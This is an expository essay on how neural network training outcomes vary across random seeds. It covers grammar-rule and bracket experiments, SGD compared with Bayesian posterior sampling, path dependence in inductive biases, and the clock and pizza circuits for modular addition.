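Transformers seemed at first to follow the linear rule, but Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained ten seeds at each of five depths for 300,000 steps. When performance on familiar sentences leveled off, which is when researchers normally stop, the best depth averaged under 40% on the questions that distinguish the two rules. By the end of training it averaged nearly 90%. The fraction of seeds that passed 80% at some point was highest at intermediate depths, and very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Depth is one part of model size, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies with the same task.

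Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 seeds per condition and tracked the networks over time. On the original data, every run's score on the revealing questions reached 0% soon after its training loss levelled off, so all the networks were following the linear rule. A seed count taken then would have given the linear rule 100%. Some runs' scores later rose, and many fluctuated for the rest of training. These fluctuations also complicate the measure that Murty and colleagues used, since a run that passes 80% once and then falls back still counts as a success.

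The training data mattered even more. Qin and colleagues kept the same questions, all of them ambiguous, and changed only the sentences the networks had to copy. Some had a clause in the middle (centre-embedded), such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". In others, any extra clause came at the end (right-branching).

| Sentences to copy | Result over 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Strong lean toward the hierarchical rule |
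| 1% right-branching | Clearly fewer hierarchical runs |
| 10% right-branching | Stable runs split between the two rules |
| 99% right-branching | Linear rule, consistently |
| All right-branching | About 25%, the same as guessing, so neither rule |

The result also depended on how varied the sentences were. When the only sentences to copy were centre-embedded, runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule if those sentences had at least 50 different grammatical structures. With fewer than five structures, the networks memorised the ones they had seen and applied no general rule to the rest. With about 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable.

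These results show a gap in the design. The two question rules fit every training question equally well, but the networks are also trained to predict every word of the copied sentences. To predict "are" after "the cabinet", it helps to know that the subject is "keys". A network that tracks clauses to do this has most of what it needs for the hierarchical question rule. The equal-fit condition therefore holds for the question rules alone but may not hold for the whole mechanism that a network uses, so part of what looks like a prior could come from fit to the copied sentences.

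Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%. If we leave out the unstable runs, the seeds fall into two groups that are easy to count. But the share then describes only the stable runs, and the proportion of runs that stabilize depends on the data. Including the unstable runs brings back the cutoff problem from the BERT experiment.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, analysed 79 transformers that essentially differed only by seed. Their figures for how well one internal feature identifies the hierarchical networks imply that 53 of the 79 (67%) gave the main auxiliary more than half the probability on average. If we read that as prior odds, it is about two to one for the hierarchical rule. But the networks were counted after 300,000 steps. If these runs went through the same early phase as those of Qin and colleagues, a count taken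 during that phase would have been 0 of 79.

Qin and colleagues also discuss an earlier Bayesian analysis, which argued that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is the simpler explanation of the data. They object that simplicity doesn't explain why the rule arrives late or why seeds disagree. I don't think the

 objection about seeds is decisive, since a posterior with substantial weight on both rules would also make seeds disagree. The late arrival is harder to square with posterior sampling. It suggests that the linear rule is quicker to learn, whatever its prior mass.

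### A third rule that nobody planned

Li and colleagues also built a simpler test with strings of brackets. A string such as "(())" is properly nested, while "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The training strings were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every one right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Strings like "())(" appeared only in the out-of-distribution test.

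The experiment used 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers. The networks also varied in their number of attention heads (parallel units that look back over the input) and in weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training. Each combination of settings had 15 runs, and all 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings.

| Layers | Networks | Counting rule | Nesting rule (at least 90% on the test) | First-bracket rule | In between |
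|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 73 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 57 |

The counting column uses a cutoff of 20% for two layers and 10% for three, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Li and colleagues conclude that networks follow one rule or another rather than spreading along a continuum. That fits the one-layer networks, but 130 of the 180 deeper ones fall between the cutoffs, even if many of them lean clearly toward nesting.

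The 18 networks in the fourth column followed a rule that the researchers had not designed into the data. On unfamiliar strings, they answered "yes" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. This rule fails on half of the invalid training strings, so the networks must have used a more accurate rule on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The rule scores about 55% on the test, so a researcher who sorted the networks with a 50% cutoff would have classified all 18 as nesting.

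*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* describes a similar case with photographs of faces, where networks could use ethnicity, gender or age equally well to get the training answers right. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

All 18 first-bracket networks came from the 30 one-layer runs without weight decay. With weight decay, all 60 one-layer networks counted. Weight decay also favoured counting in three-layer networks, but it favoured nesting in two-layer networks.

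### Fifty thousand networks and a rare solution

Sometimes one of the two solutions is so rare that a hundred runs would probably miss it. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 small recurrent networks on lookup tables. McCoy and colleagues report 5,000 in their BERT paper, but that is the size of a side experiment with shuffled task names.

A table turns each of the eight three-digit binary strings into another. If table g turns 000 into 010, and table c turns 010 into 101, then applying g and then c to 000 gives 101. The networks learned eight tables and all 64 ways of applying two in a row, but for each of the 64 combinations the researchers held back two of the eight inputs. A network can fit all the training data by memorising each combination separately, but it then has no basis for answering the held-back inputs. A network that applies one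 table after the other will get them right.

The average score on the held-back inputs was 19.6%. About 2% of the networks (roughly 1,000) scored above 80%, and 0.75% (roughly 375) scored above 90%. With the 90% cutoff, the odds against the general solution were about 130 to 1. Liška and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, and none did better than chance.

The main recipe trained networks on the single tables first and added the combinations later. When the researchers trained 7,000 networks on the combinations alone, 5.55% scored above 90%, which lowered the odds against such a score to about 17 to 1. The architecture was the same, so dropping the single-table training changed the estimate more than sevenfold.

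They then trained 1,000 more networks from the starting weights of one of the most successful networks, and another 1,000 from those of one of the worst. The two sets of results looked alike, so the order of the examples and weight updates decided which solution a run reached. For the bracket networks, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that starting weights and data order mattered about equally.

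### What carries over to another recipe

The two sets of 1,000 runs are also good evidence that seed shares are reproducible when the recipe stays the same. The recurrent networks trained on question formation give some further support. In both the 2018 and 2020 experiments, GRUs without attention and LSTMs mostly followed the linear rule, while GRUs with location-based attention, the kind used in 2018, tended to front the main auxiliary.

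*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies networks that first memorise their training data and much later start to generalise. It reports the fraction of seeds, out of at least ten, for which this happens. The computing device and the number of processor threads are held fixed, since these can also be part of a recipe, though people rarely think of them that way. Single runs had suggested three striking effects, including one in which the thread count decided the outcome, but all three disappeared with more seeds. The effect of weight decay held up. The fraction rose and then fell as weight decay increased.

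Some preferences seem to extend across architectures. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* found a consistent order of preference among cues in three quite different kinds of image network. Results for grammar are more mixed. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, found that LSTMs and transformers leaned toward hierarchical rules on their ambiguous tasks and convolutional networks leaned toward linear ones, whereas the LSTMs in the question-formation experiments strongly favored the linear rule. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave their networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. One of these networks wrote the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average, compared with 0% typically in earlier work.

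A prior measured by counting seeds is specific to the architecture, data and training length used. Li and colleagues tested how well such knowledge transfers by using only depth, number of heads and weight decay to predict which bracket networks followed the nesting rule. When the predictor was trained on other runs with the same settings, it ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one 95% of the time. When they held out every run with a given depth and weight decay, that fell to 54%, where 50% is chance.

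## A direct comparison of trained networks with randomly sampled ones

The shares in the grammar experiments shifted with depth, weight decay and training length. Testing whether such shares follow a prior requires a second estimate of the prior, made without training. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues made such an estimate for functions rather than mechanisms and compared it with the results of training.

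### Counting functions

To define functions coarsely enough to count them, they fixed a training set and a small test set, usually of 100 images, and treated two networks as having the same function if they gave the same label to every test image. All the tasks had two classes, so with 100 test images a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones. There are about 10³⁰ such strings, and a large enough network can produce any of them while fitting the training data perfectly.

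Mingard and colleagues trained a network from fresh random weights, stopped after the first epoch with no training errors, and recorded the string of labels it predicted on the test set. They repeated this 10,000 to 1,000,000 times and discarded runs that never reached zero training errors. Each string represents a function, and its frequency among the remaining runs is that function's seed share.

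The comparison used four simple binary classification tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks separated even digits from odd ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, they separated tops, coats and bags from trousers, dresses and shoes. Both tasks used 10,000 training images. The other two tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, with 45,000 training reviews, and detecting structure in the ionosphere from 34 measurements, with 301 training examples. These two tasks each had a test set of 50 examples.

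The experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, several convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and an LSTM for the reviews. They used plain SGD as well as Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, four variants that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

### A posterior without training

The other half of the comparison is the posterior, which is how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each string. Finding such weights by guessing is impractical with 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut.

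A very wide network with random weights gives random outputs, but its outputs for two similar images tend to be close. As the layers get wider, the outputs on any set of images approach a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly each pair of outputs correlates. This limit is called a Gaussian process. When some values of a Gaussian distribution are known, an exact formula gives the distribution of the rest. Applying it with the correct labels for the training images gives the distribution of outputs on the test images, which a computer can sample repeatedly. Rounding the outputs in each sample to 0 or 1 gives a function.

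The formula is exact for wide networks only if the loss is the squared error. Most classifiers use cross-entropy instead, which needs a further approximation that tends to make the probabilities too small. To correct for this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy estimates by a constant for each task. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. For the last two tasks, the cross-entropy results therefore give some evidence about which functions are more probable than others, but very little about how probable they are.

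### How close the match is

The cleanest comparison is for a fully connected network on MNIST with squared error, using a million samples each from SGD and the Gaussian process posterior. The two sets of samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

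The two methods' probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. That is very close agreement, considering that the average posterior probability of a string is about 10⁻³⁰.

The overlap was weaker in other settings. The table shows the share of training runs, and of posterior samples, that produced functions both methods found. All four rows use squared error.

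| Task | Network and optimiser | Training runs | Posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere | Fully connected, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews | LSTM, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels random | Fully connected, SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Some of the gap on the film reviews probably comes from small samples, since there were only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples. The last row shows a real disagreement. When a fifth of the training labels were random, three quarters of the runs ended at functions that posterior sampling never produced, and test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the posterior samples.

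Mingard and colleagues expected something like this, because they attribute the agreement to the huge differences in volume between functions. Random labels shrink those differences, because functions that fit noise are more complex and have more similar volumes.

Their other argument is an analogy with evolution. Training stops as soon as the errors reach zero, before it can settle into a long-run distribution, so the result depends on which solution it reaches first. The same is true in models of RNA evolution, where a search through genetic sequences tends to reach the shapes that the largest number of sequences produce, roughly in proportion to how common those shapes are among random sequences. Mingard and colleagues say the parallel needs further exploration.

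Changes to the architecture shifted probabilities in the training runs and in the posterior in the same direction, which is further evidence that the two match. For example, adding max-pooling (which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image) to the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST raised the probability of its lowest-error function in both.

### One posterior, several optimisers

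The posterior depends on the architecture and the training data, but not on the optimiser or the batch size, which is the number of examples the network sees between weight updates. So if training sampled exactly from the posterior, changing the optimiser or batch size wouldn't affect the results. The next table gives the average test error of the fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy loss.

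| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

The error varies by a factor of about 2.6 while the posterior stays the same. The effects of optimizer and batch size are also hard to predict. Adam with a batch size of 32 produced nearly the same distribution of functions as RMSprop with 128. Larger batches increased the error here but reduced it with squared-error loss. Training for 64 more passes after reaching zero training errors brought the function frequencies closer to the posterior and reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to about 1.7%.

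Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order, which is right for their question of why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all. Most of the functions that fit the data have an error near 50%, so a difference between 1% and 3% hardly matters there. Effects of this size do matter when the odds between two mechanisms are four to one.

One commenter on an alignment forum goes further and argues that the mathematics of SGD isn't relevant to practice, because large systems all use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the weight decay seems to contribute strongly to the bias.

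### From matching frequencies to prior odds

Suppose that n₁ runs end at function f₁ and n₂ runs at f₂. If training does sample from the posterior, then

n₁ / n₂ ≈ P_OPT(f₁|S) / P_OPT(f₂|S) ≈ P(f₁|S) / P(f₂|S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂)

The first step only needs enough runs. The second, which is the weakest, is the agreement that Mingard and colleagues tested. The last is exact because the likelihoods cancel.

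That link holds to within a factor of ten, which isn't precise enough for interpreting most seed counts. If the optimiser's probability is off by a factor of three for each function, possibly in opposite directions, an observed ratio of 4 to 1 is compatible with any prior odds between 36 to 1 and about 1 to 2.

Mingard and colleagues checked their approximation on a toy problem where they could sample weights at random. The network had seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew its weights 10 billion times, kept the draws that classified 32 training inputs correctly, and compared how often each function appeared with how often training produced it. The two sets of probabilities were of similar size, but SGD with cross-entropy loss made the most likely functions about twice as probable as random sampling did. If random sampling gives a function a probability of 30% and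 training gives it 60%, its odds against all other functions rise from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5.

Another problem is that the Gaussian process assumes infinitely wide layers. Two later papers, one by Pakman and colleagues and the other Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), object that such an approximation does not directly apply to practical networks. Even for infinitely wide networks, gradient descent and posterior sampling are not identical. Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes gradient descent in this limit when the steps are infinitely small. The functions it found accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior probability and 65.8% of the SGD probability.

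### What the test labels leave out

We would learn little about mechanisms even from a perfect match between function frequencies. In the stop sign example, networks that rely on colour and networks that rely on shape give the same labels on ordinary test photographs, so they all have the same function under the definition that Mingard and colleagues used. If 60% of the runs and 60% of the posterior samples had this function, the runs could still be mostly colour networks and the posterior samples mostly shape networks.

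Adding blue octagons to the test set would separate the two kinds of network. In principle, the test set can include any inputs, but each added input makes the functions rarer. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. A few well-chosen out-of-distribution inputs would probably help more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

One of their side results suggests that the MNIST runs didn't contain distinct types of network that the test images could reveal. Some of the 100 images were far harder than others, and a network's mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the separate error rates gave a good estimate of how often each function occurred. In a mixture of colour networks and shape networks, by contrast, a mistake on one blue octagon would predict a mistake on the next, because colour networks get them all wrong and shape networks get them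 all right.

The Gaussian process can't distinguish mechanisms that give the same output on every possible input, because it describes how outputs correlate and has no internal circuits to examine.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the approximation by guessing. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network got every training example right. Any network that passes this test is an exact sample from the posterior.

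The number of networks that must be sampled to find one that fits the training data grows very quickly with the size of the training set. Tossing a coin for each label would get 16 examples right about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 examples right about once in 4 billion. So Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 training images from two classes, and a small image network (LeNet) with a little over 10,000 weights. The sampled networks that fit the training images reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't.

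They compared trained and randomly sampled networks only at similar levels of loss. Scaling up the weights of a correct network lowers its loss without changing its answers, so they first normalised the weights and then sorted the networks into bins by the remaining loss. Their slides acknowledge that SGD would have done much better without the bins, because most randomly sampled networks have a high loss. Seed shares lack this correction, which matters a great deal because they count every run whatever its final loss.

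Peleg and Hein found a more basic problem with the experiment, which was that SGD started from unusually large weights. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and guessed another 2,000. When SGD's starting weights came from the same range as the guesses, −1 to 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss drops to almost nothing as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training practically stops. With the smaller starting weights that are standard, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing was unaffected, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its answers.

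They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit all 16 images. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, so SGD moves away from the typical networks that fit the data towards a small subset that generalizes better. In these experiments, the frequencies with which SGD finds functions clearly differ from those of posterior sampling, and a researcher who read them as posterior probabilities would badly overestimate the share of good functions.

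Making the network wider helped SGD but had no effect on guessing. Making it deeper hurt both, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture rather than from SGD. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most 32 images.

### Larger training sets and wider networks

The difference between 16 and 10,000 training images might explain why these experiments disagree. To test this, Pakman and colleagues needed the posterior for training sets too large for guessing. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, on networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

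The algorithm moves between weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. At each step it records the training and test accuracy, and it penalizes combinations of the two that it has already visited often, making it less likely to return to them, until it visits all combinations about equally. The size of each combination's penalty then shows how many weight settings produce it, even when these numbers differ by many orders of magnitude.

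The comparison used 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes, on networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. These runs showed the shrinking advantage of gradient descent mentioned earlier. Mingard and colleagues' comparisons of training-set sizes fit this pattern. With 1,000 training images, the functions found by posterior sampling covered only about 40% of Adagrad's runs on MNIST, and the match was much closer with 5,000 and 10,000.

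This is probably the strongest argument for treating seed shares as estimates of a posterior, since useful networks train on far more than 600 examples. But the comparison is of test accuracy, and the hundred BERT models suggest that two ways of sampling networks could give similar accuracy but different mechanisms. Extra data also helps partly by ruling out bad functions, and more photographs of red, eight-sided stop signs would not rule out classifying by colour or by shape. It is therefore unclear whether the optimiser and the posterior would converge on the same split between the two.

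Theory gives mixed results on how network size affects the comparison. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices. One theorem shows that, for activation functions such as tanh, guessing gets worse as the matrices get wider, until a guessed solution that fits the data is no better than one random draw that ignores it, while gradient descent still does well. A second theorem, for the linear version, shows that guessing gets better with depth and eventually becomes perfect. The result on width doesn't contradict the MNIST results, because those networks used ReLU, an activation function the theorem doesn't cover.

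In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a more favourable result for deep ReLU networks. Suppose a network 5 units wide and 3 layers deep could explain the data, and we draw random weights for one 100 wide and 10 deep until it fits. The large network can contain the small one in very many ways, because many of the spare units' weights can take almost any value. The networks that contain it therefore take up most of the volume. The error rate of the random network is then at most about 5 × 3 × 100 × 10 = 15,000 divided by the number of training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A version of the theorem covers training sets with some corrupted labels, which fits with the finding that posterior samples did better than SGD with random labels.

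The proof explains how an architecture could favour simple functions without help from the optimiser. But it bounds only the error of a typical random network, not the odds between two particular solutions. If colour and shape each need only a small network, the theorem doesn't determine which solution has more volume.

Two other studies look at how the optimiser moves. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as a fluid spreading through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles into something close to the posterior, except that the data count for more or less than usual (a tempered posterior) and hard-to-reach parts of the weight space count for less. This local result describes how SGD spreads out around the place it has reached, while seed shares depend on which place that is.

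Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training samples from the posterior, partly because SGD spreads out unevenly inside a basin. But they find it reasonable that training is fair between basins, because the starting weights come from the prior. If a basin covers 10% of the starting distribution, about 10% of runs will start in it.

On this view, the share of seeds that learn a mechanism measures the probability that training from a random initialization leads to it, while the prior odds depend on the probability that randomly sampled weights already implement it.

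### When the order of learning decides

The share of training runs that produce a mechanism could differ greatly from its share among randomly sampled networks if what a network learns early determines what it learns later. Hebbar and Hubinger develop this possibility in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. In the extreme case, the final network depends strongly on the circuits it built first, those circuits vary from run to run, and later training never removes them.

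The inductive bias then has no closed form. A bias has a closed form if we can compare two finished circuits and tell which one training is more likely to produce. The simplest example is a rule that the circuit with fewer connections is more likely. Without a closed form, we would need one rule for what the network learns in the first 10% of training, another for the next 10% given what it has already learned, and so on to the end.

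If most networks in a count rely on colour only because colour is quicker to learn, their share is still a reproducible result of this way of training. But the size or simplicity of the finished colour mechanism doesn't explain that share, and a researcher who used the share to predict the result of a different training schedule could be badly wrong.

At the other extreme, the order of learning doesn't matter, and late changes erase whatever the network learned first. Hebbar and Hubinger don't take a side. They list eight properties that could vary separately, including how much runs differ, whether early circuits survive and whether a closed form exists, and guess that all eight tend to go together.

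The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Many of the transformers trained on question formation later dropped the rule they learned first, but the share of lookup-table networks that found the general solution depended heavily on early training.

A commenter on the post offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training runs already replicate so well. Another disagreed, citing a small network, 500 units wide, that learned to separate two groups of points. Training with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, gave a different boundary between the groups from training without it. Using the penalty for only the first 100 steps or so also changed the boundary, and the change lasted at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed.

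The second commenter argues that almost every seed can lead to the same outcome even when training is highly path dependent. Suppose all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts end at the same solution. Finding the rare one by chance would take about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. A simple intervention early in training can easily supply those 50 bits. For example, adding a penalty for the first 100 steps might lead every run to a solution that no researcher would ever see by changing the seed.

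The first commenter replied that they agreed about the facts and only used the term "path dependent" differently. They would not apply it to a recipe if the path makes no difference across the runs the recipe actually produces. Under either usage, a hundred runs out of a hundred with the same mechanism show that this recipe reliably produces it, but not that the mechanism has an overwhelming prior mass or that the result would survive a slightly different warm-up.

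This also suggests a test that needs neither a Gaussian process nor randomly sampled networks. The posterior depends on the training examples but not on their order. If training draws samples from it, changing only the first few hundred steps, with the same data and final objective, should not change the share of seeds that learn each mechanism. If the shares do change, they depend at least partly on the training path.

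The answer may well depend on what we measure. One commenter expects little path dependence for the loss, but a moderate to high amount for specific representations and behaviours. This fits the evidence so far, since training and random sampling agree best in studies of ordinary test data, and seeds differ most in tests of particular behaviours.

How much the training path matters could also depend on the kind of training. Another commenter expects it to matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, so an early habit changes the data it sees next. In ordinary language-model pretraining, the text is the same whatever the model does.

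## Modular addition: one function computed by different circuits

Mingard and colleagues counted networks by their answers, a method that can't distinguish two networks that give the same answer to every possible input. Small networks that learn modular addition show how often this can happen. The task has few enough inputs to check them all, and researchers have worked out much of how the trained networks work.

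Modular addition is clock arithmetic. The count on a clock starts again at 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo the prime 59. Each network trained on a random 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs. The researchers dropped every run that made any mistake on the other 20%, so the remaining networks all compute the same function.

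### Two ways to add on a circle

Many of these networks arrange the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. They store a and b as the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers run around the circle in order, and with k = 17 each number sits 17 places past the previous one. A network can combine the two points in two ways.

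The clock procedure adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°. Doubling that gives 120°, the position of 4. The numbers 7 and 9 also add to 4 modulo 12. Their midpoint lies at 240°, and doubling that gives 480°, which is 120° again. So the midpoints of all pairs that add to 4 lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for the twelve answers cut the disc into slices. The midpoint is

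cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

To double the angle, the network uses absolute values and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, causes problems when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

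### Telling the clock from the pizza

The extra factor also gives a way to identify the procedure. For the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) equals 1, so a clock network should give every correct answer the same score, while a pizza network's score should depend on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance:

q = (average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread over all pairs)

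where "spread" means standard deviation. A value near 0 means that the difference between a and b determines the score, as in the pizza procedure. Their two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

The other measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between an output score's response to small changes in the embedding of a (the numbers that represent a inside the network) and its response to the same changes in the embedding of b. Taking a midpoint treats a and b alike, so the two responses should match. Multiplying makes the effect of changing a depend on b, so they generally differ. The same two networks scored 99.4% and 33.4%.

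The measures still need cutoffs. Zhong and colleagues say pizza networks typically have a distance irrelevance below 0.4, but they used 0.6 as the boundary between the two procedures. They also note that a network can use the clock procedure for some of its circles and the pizza procedure for others.

### Changing the strength of attention

A clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide because it scales its inputs by weights that it computes from those inputs. A pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary ReLU layers produce easily. To see whether this affects what networks learn, Zhong and colleagues mixed normal attention with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight:

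M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the normal table of attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α is the attention rate. Each run used a random α between 0 and 1. At low α the networks with circles were mostly pizzas, and at high α mostly clocks, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks switched to clocks at a higher α. The researchers think this is because extra width strengthens the ReLU layers more than it strengthens attention. With full attention (α = 1) and a width of 1,024, eight times their default, they found a pizza network after several tries.

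They plot these results without giving an overall percentage of clocks. Such a percentage would not be a seed share, because every run had a different recipe. If the switch happened at α = 0.3, for example, sampling α evenly between 0 and 1 would give 70% clocks, while sampling it evenly between 0 and 0.5 would give 40%. A seed share is defined only for a fixed α and width. Because the change is sharp, that share is probably close to 0 or 1 for most recipes, and in between only near the boundary.

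The comparison also leaves out most of the runs. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not study how these networks perform addition, leaving that to future work. The ratio of clocks to pizzas therefore compares only two mechanisms, and most runs may use other, unnamed ones.

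When the researchers looked matters too. In one run with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two procedures are the same. They studied the neurons just after attention, whose inputs are approximately

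cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ between neurons. They took all the neurons with one frequency and looked at the shape that their inputs trace over all 3,481 sums. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the shape is a flat disc, which is the pizza's disc of midpoints. If they vary independently, it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the clock's plain circle can't occur at this stage.

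They applied this method to a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and got a disc for both. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Networks with constant attention and networks with full attention had nearly the same distribution of shifts. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, usually formed a torus.

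This is good evidence that the clock networks use more of the pizza procedure than their name suggests, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical. The study compares designs, and networks with full attention vary a lot among themselves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither of the older measures always separates the two designs, but by their own statistics gradient symmetricity still differs strongly between them. They also found that a few neurons in the full-attention networks receive a term that depends directly on a + b, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication. The clock and the pizza may differ only in degree.

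*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* groups the networks even more broadly, by comparing their computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are neighbours on its circle, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. On this account, clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all implement the same algorithm in different ways.

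Pizza networks could be divided further, because two of them could double the angle in different ways. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by listing the layer's output for every input, which does not show how the layer computes it.

### Shared parts, different choices

Runs also differ in their frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied them in a wider family of tasks called group operations. A group is a set in which any two members combine to give a member of the set, under a few rules. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5, because doing one rearrangement after another is itself a rearrangement.

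A representation of a group assigns each member a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the members. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic representations. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa, and each frequency gives a separate representation. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and score each candidate answer against the result. A network can use any subset of the basic representations that gets the answers right.

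They trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each. All the networks fitted this description, but the subset, its size and the order in which the network learned its members varied from run to run. They call this weak universality and reject strong universality, under which every run would produce the same features and circuits.

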